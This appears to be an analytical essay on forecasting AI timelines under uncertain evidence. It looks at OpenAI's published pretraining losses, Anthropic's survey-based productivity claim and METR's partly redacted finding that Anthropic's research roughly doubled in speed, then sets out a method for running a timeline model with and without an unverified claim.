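Two years later, OpenAI's loss data made it possible to check part of the story. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published each model's log-perplexity, which is the pretraining loss on a fixed set of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, averaged over all the tokens.

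OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5. Faisal reports that its loss was about 0.876, compared with about 0.903 for GPT-4o. By Raschka's definition, the typical probability given to the correct token rose from about 40.5% to 41.6%. So pretraining still worked, and the drop in loss equals about 15 months of progress at the average rate for 2022 through 2025, which Cotra and Denain put at 0.022 a year. But the loss has fallen faster since February 2026, at a rate of 0.156 a year, and at that rate the same drop would take about two months.

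The employees seem to have described OpenAI's pretraining fairly well, though OpenAI's record starts at GPT-3.5, so it can't be used to check their comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The slow period continued after their reports. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart, with GPT-4.5 as the exception.

But the reports were badly misleading as a forecast of AI progress. GPT-4.5 scored only 137 on Anthropic's internal capability index, well below o3, which had a worse pretraining loss but far more reinforcement learning. Three of the four measures Epoch AI examined sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd notes the irony that Epoch AI dates the faster trend to the year people were saying pretraining had hit a wall.

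Epoch AI's capability index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, roughly twice its earlier pace. A forecaster who responded to the Orion story by halving the old pace would have expected about 7 points over the next two years, whereas the new trend gives 28. That forecaster would have mistakenly applied a claim about one input, pretraining, to the output of the whole model.

### What the loss curves leave open

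The losses are now published, but the reason for the break in early 2026 is still unverified. In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, in similar terms. If gw is right, much of the new pace comes from catching up, so forecasters shouldn't extrapolate it far. The explanation also makes the 2024 slowdown look more like one company's problem than a limit of the method.

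The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. A missing correction would affect comparisons with GPT-4 more than the later comparisons.

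Capability indexes show no matching break. METR published a possible explanation on December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use many output tokens, and loss could miss such differences because it measures the prediction of one token at a time. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

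Anthropic's curve is inconclusive because the company measured loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared. Kaplan considers loss useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining. A timeline model can use loss for that purpose, with a separate input for what reinforcement learning adds.

### Anthropic's fourfold productivity gain

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview reported a roughly fourfold productivity gain, based on a staff survey. Anthropic wrote that it took the result seriously and that it fit the company's experience. Greenblatt thought a true fourfold speed-up was very unlikely, but worked out what would follow from one.

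Greenblatt's median forecast put AI that automates coding four years away, and a fourfold speed-up would have cut that to about 1.3 years. For AI that matches human researchers across AI research and development, the forecast would have fallen from five years to 2.5. Most of the change came from the fact that such a speed-up would mean the models were much closer to these milestones than Greenblatt had believed. A forecaster who enters a faster rate of progress in a timeline model without also moving the starting point would miss this.

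"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Greenblatt takes it to mean that the AI tools are worth as much as having every employee think, write, code and hold meetings four times as fast. A survey might instead measure how much longer last week's tasks would have taken without AI. This second figure is usually higher, because people take on tasks that AI makes easy. In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), written just before the system card came out, Greenblatt guessed that engineers would put it at 3 to 20 times when the true speed-up was about 1.6. A survey result of 4 is therefore quite likely even if the speed-up is small, and its likelihood ratio is not far above 1.

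The exponent for researchers matters too. This table gives the speed of overall AI progress in Greenblatt's model when experiment compute stays the same.

| Speed-up of researchers | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55 times | 1.09 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| 4 times | 1.34 | 1.76 | 2.09 |
| 10 times | 1.66 | 2.70 | 3.67 |

Anthropic wrote that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger than the one it observed, which means about 40x. Greenblatt's formula puts the required uplift at 5.3x, or between 4x and 21x across the plausible exponents, and the AI Futures model puts it at about 8x. Either Anthropic had a very different model of research, or it meant something different by "productivity" than Greenblatt did.

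In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the earlier survey in it was also weak evidence, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Evidence from work output is harder to dismiss, though it also needs a model to interpret it. METR's research *Notes* page summarizes a July argument by Thomas Kwa that Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, which under standard economic assumptions implies that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's productivity.

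### METR's assessment and its redactions

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study based on extensive access to Anthropic's internal data. Its central estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration. But according to the study, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative.

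Readers have to treat the redacted part as testimony from a source with first-hand access. The testimony is good because METR could share its main conclusions freely and disclose which of them depended on redacted information. The result also went against what people in the field expected, since Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But this is still one source, because AP (2026) and the many commentators who repeated that Anthropic was moving twice as fast were all relying on METR.

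Anthropic's public report in August said that AI sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) contrasts this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence was accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

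Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backward from METR's result. If overall progress doubled while compute growth stayed the same, algorithms must be improving perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If researchers and experiment compute matter equally, the researchers' speed-up is the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra settled on about 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally reported about 12 times, but they may again have been answering the easier question about their current tasks, so the match is weaker support than it looks.

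The cause of the acceleration is the most contested part, and METR's reasons for attributing it to AI are redacted. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that has run since that year, suggests that Anthropic may have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI, but a year later. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's public data and found that a one-time jump with Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well.

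### Running the model with and without the claim

If a milestone would be six years away at Anthropic's old pace, a forecaster can enter each version of the claim into the timeline model and see how it affects the date.

| Version of the claim | Years to milestone |
|---|---|
| No acceleration | 6.0 |
| 1.3 times as fast, the low end of METR's interval | 4.6 |
| 1.63 times, dprkay's alternative | 3.7 |
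| 1.97 times | 3.0 |
| 2 times | 3.0 |
| 3 times, the high end | 2.0 |
| 2 times now, doubling every year | 1.6 |

The last row assumes that AI caused the speed-up and that better AI will keep increasing it. After T years, progress then equals 2(2^T − 1)/ln 2 years at the old pace, which reaches 6 when T is about 1.6.

This forecast depends heavily on the cause, giving three years for a lasting one-time improvement from reinforcement learning and about half that for a self-reinforcing process. Whether the figure was 1.97 or 2 makes no difference to the forecast, though it may matter for Anthropic's safety policy.

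The same comparison works for any unverified claim.

1. List the model's inputs and mark each one as published, reported, estimated or guessed. Note which ones the claim affects, including those that somebody derived from it.

2. Run the model without the claim, using the prior written down before it appeared.

3. Run it again as if the claim were true, after translating the claim into what the input measures. A survey answer about productivity can't go straight into a slot for the speed-up of researchers.

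4. Report both results, and the probability of the claim next to them.

5. Spend time on checking only if the two results differ enough to change a decision.

When inputs are linked, the second run has to change them together. In the earlier example, lowering compute growth from 10-fold to 3-fold raised algorithms' share of progress from 50% to 76%. In Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold speed-up of researchers makes overall progress 1.57 times as fast with the 50% share and 1.87 times as fast with the 76% share. Testing the two claims one at a time would miss part of their combined effect.

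Reporting both results also shows how much the forecast depends on the claim, which a weighted average can hide. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that Anthropic's fourfold gain was real in Greenblatt's sense, and that each of Greenblatt's medians for automated coding has a 90% interval of a factor of four either way. The weighted median falls only from 4 years to about 3.6, and the chance of automated coding within two years rises from 21% to 25%. Confirming the claim would raise that chance to 70%, which a reader who saw only the 25% wouldn't know.

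Many well-known rumors do not affect a timeline model's forecast. For example, a model that projects dates from capability scores does not use parameter counts, so a forecaster using it does not need to investigate whether Mythos has 5 or 10 trillion parameters.

The cause of Anthropic's acceleration is worth much more effort to investigate, and outsiders can look for evidence without seeing the redacted data. OpenAI already had its speed-up from reasoning models in 2024. If AI-driven research made Anthropic faster, OpenAI's capability scores should show a second acceleration as its own models become as useful to researchers as Anthropic's, but there is no reason to expect one if Anthropic sped up because it adopted reinforcement learning late. OpenAI's faster-falling loss points toward AI-driven research, unless gw is right about catching up, while the steady capability indexes so far point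 toward late adoption.
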